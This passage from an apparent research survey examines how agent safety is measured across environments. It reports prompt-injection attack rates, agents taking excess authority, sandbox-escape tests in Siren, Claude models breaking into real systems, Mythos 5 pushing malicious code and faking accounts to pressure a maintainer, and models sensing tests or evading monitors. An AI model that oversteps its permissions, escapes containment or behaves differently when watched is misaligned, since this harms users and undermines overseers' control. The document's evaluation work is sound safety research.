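Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that counting refusals is a mistake when the model is an agent. A harmful text is harmful whoever asked for it, so a model can avoid the harm by declining to write it. Whether deleting a file is harmful depends on what the user authorized, and the command itself does not contain that information. They propose that an aligned action must meet three conditions:

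1. *Competence*: the action accomplishes what the user intends.
2. *Restraint*: the authority it uses lies within the authority the user granted, or auth(a) ⊆ A.
3. *Resistance*: the action does not obey a malicious request or an instruction that someone planted in a document or web page.

Suppose a user asks two agents to tidy one email folder. One uses a tool that works only on that folder, and the other uses a tool that can act on the whole account. Only the first agent shows restraint, but a test that records just refusal and compliance gives both the same score because both complied with a harmless request.

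This is a sound objection to using refusal as the only measure, but refusal is still needed alongside the three conditions, as the burner task shows. If the user doesn't know that the can might explode, a robot that puts it on the burner does what the user asked, uses only the authority it was given and obeys no malicious instruction. On a plain reading, it meets all three conditions, yet it may still injure someone. Li and Zhao could reply that the user's real intention excludes an explosion. To respect that intention, the robot must recognize the danger and refuse or ask, which is the behavior Sun and colleagues measured.

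#### How often agents take too much authority

Li and Zhao also claim that excess authority is the dominant failure of agents. Their evidence is *FORTIS*, a benchmark by Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) that covers email, online shopping and files. In the first test, ten models chose among written skills with different levels of authority. They chose wrongly in 36–53% of 600 cases, almost always by taking a skill with more authority than the request required. In the second test, the models received a skill and chose tools for it. They went beyond the smallest sufficient set in 44–61% of 1,543 cases.

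These rates probably overstate the danger. In the second test, any tool outside the smallest sufficient set counted as excess authority, even a harmless one. The benchmark also deliberately made broad tools attractive by requiring fewer details to use them, and the models named tools but didn't run them. It included no harmful requests, so it can't show that excess authority is more common than a failure to refuse. Only six of the ten models declined to act in under 1.5% of cases, though Li and Zhao say this of the models in general. GPT-5.4 gave no usable answer in 23% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 15%.

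Studies of coding agents' actions support the concern. *SNARE* (2026) found unauthorized actions in about 20% of harmless tasks across 20 combinations of agent and model, though it designed its scenarios to provoke them.

Li and Zhao conclude that training can't teach an agent restraint, because the model never sees what authority it has, and that software outside the model must enforce the limits. FORTIS supports the conclusion about enforcement better than the one about training. Models exceeded limits stated in the skill document, which is a good reason for outside enforcement but also shows that they had information about their authority. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) tested coding agents on harmless tasks, and a review, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), reports that the coding agent Claude Code took unrequested actions in none of its runs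 when the prompt stated what it was allowed to do, compared with 17.1% when the prompt didn't. An agent that follows a stated limit has learned some restraint, even if it can't infer the limit itself.

### Differences between agent settings

Safety also varies among settings where the model always acts as an agent. *CLAWSAFETY* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 120 cases to test whether an attacker could mislead a personal assistant with access to a user's files and email by hiding instructions in a workspace file, an email or a web page. In OpenClaw, an agent framework that connects a model to its tools, attack success ranged from 40% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 75% for GPT-5.1.

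The source of the instructions mattered as much as the model. Attacks on Sonnet succeeded 55% of the time through workspace files, 45% through emails and 20% through web pages. All five models were most vulnerable to files and least to web pages. Attacks succeeded almost twice as often in software operations as in legal work.

The evidence on frameworks is weaker. Sonnet's overall rate was 40.0% in OpenClaw, 45.8% in NemoClaw and 48.6% in Nanobot, and in Nanobot emails were more dangerous than files. But the percentages for NemoClaw and Nanobot fit 24 cases per channel rather than the benchmark's 40, so those frameworks may have been tested on a different selection of cases. Differences of this size could also be due to chance.

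The benchmark shows variation between agent settings, not a gap between agents and chat. Wei and colleagues present these results as evidence that models that are safe in chat become unsafe as agents, but they did not give the models matching requests in chat. Resisting a planted instruction is also a different task from refusing a user.

A much larger experiment suggests that a framework has little effect on average if it leaves the question intact. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models for bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and over-refusal, scoring more than 60,000 answers. Two frameworks changed the average safety score by less than one percentage point. A third lowered it by 7.3 points because it split up the questions and dropped most of the multiple-choice options. The third framework's effect also varied widely between models, lowering Claude Opus 4.6's score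 on the sycophancy test by 17 points and raising Llama 4's by 19.

### Scoring and realism

Some of the gap between settings may come from how researchers score the answers. Gringras found that turning multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones, which also required a different scoring method, changed measured safety by about 5 to 20 points on some tests. Replacing the language-model judge with a search for refusal phrases would have changed four of five findings.

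The *AgentHarm* comparison has a similar problem. A language model judged the chat answers, while a program checked for harmful tool calls once tools were visible, so the scoring method changed at the same step as the first large drop in refusals. The judge may also have counted remarks about missing tools as refusals, which would inflate the chat rate. But the later drop from 77% to 53% occurred under a single scoring method, so the change in scoring can't explain the whole gap.

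*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six leading commercial and open models on requests that either named the tools or stated only a goal. Naming the tools made no significant difference for five of the models, but GPT-5.2 made forbidden calls about 10 percentage points more often when the prompt named them.

They also found runs in which a model made a forbidden call and then refused in its final answer. With prompts that encouraged tool use, this happened in 79% of GPT-5.2's refusals. The researchers scored only the text after the last call, so a model could have opened a record, seen what it contained and then declined to share it. That is still a violation if opening the record was forbidden, but it differs from announcing a refusal and acting anyway.

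Unrealistic tasks could make models less careful too. Gupta and colleagues recorded tool calls without running them. In one run, Gemma said it had only simulated a search for privileged legal files, yet its output contained the call. In another, it invented a patient number to complete a request. A model might treat such a call as an illustration, though real software would execute it. This explanation is less plausible for the physical robot, where the refusal rate was close to the rate in simulation. Evaluation awareness could have the opposite effect, since a model that suspects it is being tested may refuse more often than in ordinary use.

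### What a gap between settings cannot show

We cannot tell how a gap between chat and tool use arose by measuring only the finished model, even if we measure the gap perfectly. Suppose a model refuses 80% of harmful requests in chat and 50% of the same requests with tools, a gap of 30 points. Training on agent tasks made the model safer with tools if it refused 30% of those requests before the training, but less safe if it refused 70%.

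The gap can also grow without the model becoming less safe in any environment. For example, if more safety training raises the refusal rate in chat from 80% to 95% and leaves the rate with tools at 50%, the gap widens from 30 to 45 points.

No comparison of chat with tools or robots tested the same model before and after a particular kind of training. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* explicitly leaves open whether the gap comes from pretraining, safety training, training on tool use, or some combination of these. The results fit Kutasov and colleagues' explanation that safety training consisted mostly of chats and did not cover agent tasks. They also fit the theory that safe behavior generalizes less easily than skill.

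Pan and colleagues suggest that training on tool use may damage refusal, because it repeatedly pairs structured tool descriptions with actions and the format itself may become a cue to act. They did not test this, but it is plausible given Hahm and colleagues' finding that training on records of agents at work made some models more likely to begin a reply with an action. To test it directly, a developer would need to give matched requests, with the tool descriptions in both formats, to versions of a model saved before and after its training on tool use.

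## How to test an agent that will work in many environments

Testing a finished agent in one environment shows little about its safety in others and nothing about which experience caused a problem. Finding out both requires measuring the skill and safety of several saved versions of the agent in many environments.

### A grid of source and target environments

The results fit in a grid. Each row is a version of the agent, saved before or after a stage of training, and each column is a test environment. In the invented example below, the first number in each cell is the percentage of harmless tasks completed, and the second is the percentage of harmful tasks attempted.

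| Version of the agent | Web shop | Command line | Email | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 40 / 30 | 50 / 20 | 60 / 10 | 15 / 80 |
| After web training | 70 / 10 | 52 / 20 | 61 / 25 | 15 / 80 |
| After web, then coding training | 68 / 12 | 75 / 15 | 62 / 27 | 17 / 79 |
| Same weights, with an experience memory | 72 / 20 | 78 / 22 | 64 / 40 | 17 / 80 |

Web training made this agent safer in the web shop but not with the robot arm, where it still attempted 80% of harmful tasks. In email, web training raised the share of harmful tasks the agent attempted from 10% to 25%, while its skill barely changed. The stored notes later raised that share from 27% to 40% without any change to the weights.

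The example leaves out over-refusal, which a real grid should also include. Prompts, tools and scoring must be the same in every row, because in Fu and colleagues' experiments, changing the prompt affected scores more than training in another environment did.

The third row shows what coding training does to an agent that has already had web training. To measure the effect of coding training on its own, researchers have to train a second copy of the starting model only on coding. They should also repeat the training with different random seeds, since the seed alone made a large difference in Golechha and colleagues' runs.

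Some columns should cover held-out environments. An environment no longer counts as held out once a developer has used its results to adjust the training. Other columns should cover prompts that resemble the training prompts, because some models misbehave only on prompts like these.

For the memory row, researchers need to test the same weights with an empty memory, with real notes, and with neutral text of the same length. Some of the notes should come from environments other than the one being tested. Testing at several points as the memory fills also makes sense, because safety can collapse suddenly, as it did in Shao and colleagues' customer service agent.

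### When to report the average and when the worst environment

The largest increase in any single environment from one row to the next reveals the damage from web training, but the average and the worst result do not. Averaged over the four environments, the share of harmful tasks attempted falls from 35% to 34% after web training, even though it more than doubles in email. An average also hid a large drop when Xi and colleagues trained a model in BabyAI. The worst result is the robot arm's 80%, which is the same before and after web training.

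The average result across environments is the right figure for estimating total harm when failures are minor and reversible, provided the tester weights each environment by how often people will use the agent there. The result in the worst environment matters more when a single failure could be severe or permanent, or when attackers can choose where to use the agent, since they will look for the environment where it is weakest.

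The worst observed result, however, exaggerates the agent's true failure rate in that environment. Suppose an agent has a true failure rate of 5% in each of 20 environments, and researchers run 100 episodes (attempts at a task) in each. By chance alone, the highest of the 20 observed rates will average about 9%. Researchers should therefore test the environment that looked worst again, with new episodes, before reporting its failure rate.

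### Why more episodes cannot replace more environments

Twenty environments with 100 episodes each give 2,000 results, but results from the same environment tend to be alike. The within-environment correlation ρ measures how alike they are, as the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between environments. The choice of environment makes no difference if ρ is 0, while a ρ of 1 means every episode in an environment has the same result, so running more than one adds no information.

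With k environments and m episodes in each, the results carry as much information about the average over all environments as this number of independent episodes:

n_eff = km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For ρ = 0.3, that gives

2,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.3) = 2,000 / 30.7 ≈ 65

If the agent fails in 10% of episodes, the 95% margin of error is about 7 percentage points. Treating all 2,000 episodes as independent would understate it as 1.3 points. Doubling the number of episodes in each environment raises the effective number only from 65 to 66, and adding more can never raise it past 67 (20 divided by 0.3). Spreading the original 2,000 episodes over 200 environments would raise the effective number to about 540.

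The value of 0.3 is only an example, and testers should estimate ρ from their own results. The correction applies only if the 20 environments are a sample of a larger population. If the agent will work only in those 20, testers can count all 2,000 episodes.

Comparing two versions of an agent on the same tasks can give smaller margins than these, because fixed differences between environments cancel out. The precision then depends on how much the change between versions varies from one environment to another. It can vary a lot, as it did after BabyAI training.

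### What 30 environments without a failure establish

Suppose researchers draw 30 environments at random and the agent passes in all of them. If a share p of all environments would produce a failure, the chance of drawing 30 without one is (1 − p)³⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the 95% upper limit:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

The agent could still fail in up to about 9.5% of environments. Lowering that limit to 1% would require testing it in 299 environments without a failure.

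Even this assumes that testing will reveal a bad environment. If an agent does harm in 1% of episodes in some environment, it has a 37% chance of completing 100 episodes there without doing any. If all the bad environments were like that, the upper limit on their share would be about 15%.

### Why random drawing is hard

Researchers can't sample from every environment an agent will encounter because nobody has a complete list. They can only use environments that they can build, reset and run safely, which rules out some, such as a company's live payment system. If the agent is already in use, they can rebuild a random selection of real sessions, though these represent only past use. For a new agent, they can list the tools, permissions, types of user and kinds of stored notes it may encounter, then draw combinations at random. The 9.5% limit then applies to combinations drawn from this list.

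Environments that look separate may also share a weakness. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests, all built by the same outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the test environments to the open internet. Thirty tests from one supplier therefore can't be treated as independent, and designers may be wrong about how their own environment is set up.

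Many safety tests deliberately search for failures instead of sampling situations at random, so they are good at finding what can go wrong but can't show how often it will. Anthropic's alignment researchers publish rough failure frequencies for scenarios they found by searching for interesting failures, and Anthropic advises caution in reading them. The scenarios often contain details tailored to the models the researchers were working with, so another model may look safer only because nobody has found the version of the scenario that would make it fail.

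#### What deployment changes

After deployment, users connect new tools and grant new permissions, the agent's memory fills up, and attackers look for weak points. The number of runs also grows. An agent that fails once in a million sessions would almost certainly pass a test of 2,000 episodes, but would fail about 100 times in 100 million sessions.

Deployment can also be safer than the test. In the four incidents, the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released models. Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack.

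### How developers and public institutes test in 2026

Anthropic's broadest safety test is an automated audit. According to *Section 4a*, a set of notes on the company's report about Claude Mythos Preview, the audit ran 2,300 sessions over about 1,150 scenarios, some with real computer tools in a sandbox. Running only about two sessions per scenario is a sensible use of effort. If the correlation between results from the same scenario were 0.3, the sessions would provide as much information as nearly 1,800 independent ones. The true number is probably lower, because scenarios written for the same audit are likely to resemble one another.

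The company's report on Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, also covers other settings. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses sections of the report, including those on pilot use, impossible tasks, sandbox escapes and publishing harmful content to public software registries.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI companies' models as an outside evaluator. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) covers subjects including cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, autonomous behavior, safeguards and influence on people. In one test, AISI checked whether models would continue sabotage that was already under way. Mythos Preview actively did so 7% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 4%, Claude Opus 4.6 3%, and Claude Opus 4.7 never. AISI advises caution because models increasingly recognize tests and the tests cover only some kinds of misbehavior.

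These tests compare finished models, so they supply single rows of a grid and can't show what any stage of training did.

#### One environment that changed a risk rating

A single environment can still overturn a favorable judgment. Anthropic (2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from Claude Mythos 5's own misbehavior as very low. In July 2026, AISI found that the model had gone far beyond its task in a security challenge. The task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and AISI had left internet access on, as was then its standard practice. AISI (2026) reports that in the worst incident, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no harm.

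The model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The 95% range for the true rate is roughly 11% to 35%. All the runs used the same challenge, so this range does not apply to other environments.

For the next model, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) raised the rating from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, treats misalignment that appears everywhere separately from misalignment that depends on context. One limitation it lists is that the context-dependent kind may be more harmful and harder to find than the company expects.

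### What a sandbox test shows about Mythos 5.2

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks an agent can reach. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test Anthropic built to see what models do when they could escape a sandbox. The model gets a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and something outside the sandbox would help it finish.

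*Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes Siren, Anthropic's honeypot system, which has 26 flawed sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios. The helpful item outside the sandbox might be a file, a credential or a simulated internet service. Some prompts stress urgency or include a request to search, but none includes an instruction to leave the sandbox or permission to use what lies outside. A second, hardened sandbox surrounds the weak one to protect real systems.

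*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. These figures appear to come from Siren, which distinguishes between reaching outside the sandbox, using what is there, and using it without reasonable authorization. The table gives percentages of scenarios, and any range in it covers Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models together.

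| Behavior | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reached outside or tried to | – | 21–32 |
| Used something from outside | 39 | 3.1 |
| Used it without reasonable authorization | 25.8 | 0.6–1.6 |

Chance can't explain the difference between 39% and 3.1%. Even if the correlation between scenarios in the same sandbox (ρ) were 0.3, the 1,700 scenarios across 26 sandboxes would be as informative as about 84 independent ones, and the 36-point gap would still be more than six times its standard error. The test therefore establishes that Mythos 5.2 is much less likely than Mythos 5 to take something tempting outside a weakened sandbox.

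This result does not show that Mythos 5.2 stays inside its sandbox, since the newest models still reached outside in at least a fifth of scenarios. It also doesn't cover email, payments or robots. 杨 reports that Anthropic thinks training on respecting boundaries, through both supervised examples and reinforcement learning, may have contributed to the improvement, but has not identified all the causes. If that training is the explanation, Siren may resemble the training environments, and the improvement may be smaller in environments that don't. Anthropic could test this by running versions of the model saved before and after that training through Siren and some unrelated environments.

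### Evaluation awareness

A model may also behave well in a test because it suspects that it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This does not mean that the model was sure, or that the suspicion changed its behavior. The figure also comes from AISI's own test, so it doesn't show how often the model was suspicious in Siren.

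Evaluation awareness would be harmless if models behaved the same whether or not they suspected a test, a property that cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, calls evaluation invariance. The trouble is that a high rate of suspicion leaves few cases for checking this. Let s be the share of test cases in which the model suspects a test, h₁ its rate of harmful behavior in those cases, and h₂ its rate in the others:

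observed rate = s × h₁ + (1 − s) × h₂

Suppose s is 96% and the observed rate of harm is 1%. If the model never did harm when it was suspicious, it did harm in 25% of the remaining 4% of cases. That assumption is extreme and isn't an estimate, but it is consistent with the observed rate.

Models sometimes suspect they are being tested without writing it down. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, found unwritten suspicion in about 29% of Mythos Preview's test transcripts. Anthropic has since used such tools to look for cases where awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice. It flagged 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But as cheema points out, Anthropic gives little indication of whether the awareness made behavior better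 or worse, or by how much.

In the security challenge that went wrong, Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the challenge and found that the model's justifications for this belief were invalid. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. They therefore recommend counting bad behavior as important evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

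An agent's suspicion that it is being tested also affects comparisons. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they noticed the evaluation. In a grid, a training stage that made an agent better at recognizing tests could appear to have made it safer. An agent could likewise look safer in an environment with obvious signs of a test than in a realistic one.

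Each cell should therefore include how often the agent suspected a test. Simply comparing suspicious with unsuspicious episodes can mislead, because the obviously dangerous tasks may be the ones that arouse suspicion. It is better to give the same task with and without signs of a test, chosen at random, and compare the results. For ambiguous cases, AISI's research agenda *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* similarly suggests running many variations of the same situation to find out whether a bad action was a misunderstanding or a real tendency. It also raises the question of how to tell when a test has become so adversarial that it amounts to a jailbreak.

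### When the full grid costs too much

An agent with five training stages has six saved versions, including the one from before the first stage. Testing each version in 20 environments, with 100 harmless and 100 harmful tasks in each, takes 24,000 episodes. Testing three states of the memory brings this to 72,000, and using three training seeds brings it to 216,000. Separate copies for each source environment also need their own training runs. A large developer could run this many episodes in text environments but hardly with physical robots. Outside testers usually can't run these tests because they don't have the saved versions.

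Researchers can run fewer episodes by testing only the first and last versions in every environment, which takes 8,000 episodes with an empty memory. They then test the versions in between only in environments where safety got worse. This misses damage that a later stage repaired. That damage may still matter if the repair is shallow, as it was in Beigi and colleagues' coding model, which quickly relearned to cheat.

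Another is to run fewer episodes in more environments. If setting up an environment costs c times as much as running an episode, the most informative number of episodes per environment for estimating an average is

m = √( c × (1 − ρ) / ρ )

With c = 100 and ρ = 0.3, this is about 15 episodes per environment. The budget for 20 environments with 100 episodes each would instead cover 34 environments with 15 each, raising the effective number of episodes from 65 to 98. Fifteen episodes will often miss a rare failure, though, so it is worth running many more in any environment where a single failure would be serious.

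#### Monitoring in use

Monitoring covers environments that nobody thought to test. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* describes oversight as auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in use, and investigating incidents afterwards. After the four break-ins, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged. Anthropic reported that this found the same four incidents and no others as severe. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the four because it left out a set of tests that also had internet access.

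Monitors miss things as well, so AISI treats the cheating rates from its automated monitor as lower bounds. It also reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) says OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra performs better but is also better at avoiding monitoring. A monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards also can't undo a payment or restore a deleted file.

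#### Limits on permissions

Restricting what an agent can do can limit damage even if its safe behavior fails to carry over to a new environment. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) splits the risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Safeguards and training have steadily reduced the likelihood, but the possible damage grows as agents gain capabilities and access. If failures become ten times rarer while the damage from each grows twentyfold, the expected damage doubles.

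Telling the agent its limits also helps. In Siren, attempts to reach outside the sandbox fell by at least 68% when the system prompt described the sandbox and its rules and told the model to stop and report if it lacked permission. The newest models made such attempts in about 2% of scenarios or less. Anthropic then added a tool for reporting holes in the sandbox and checked each action before it ran. With all three measures, 杨 reports, unauthorized use fell to zero in five models and to 0.1% in Mythos 5. These results come from the same weakened sandboxes, and Anthropic says the measures are no substitute for configuring a sandbox properly.

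Tight limits make an agent less useful, so developers have to decide when to loosen them. They can begin with access to one folder or a test account and extend it as results come in from each kind of environment. If an agent has no failures in thirty test environments, it could still fail in up to 9.5% of environments, at 95% confidence. That might be acceptable for an agent that drafts email, but it is too high for one that can send payments.
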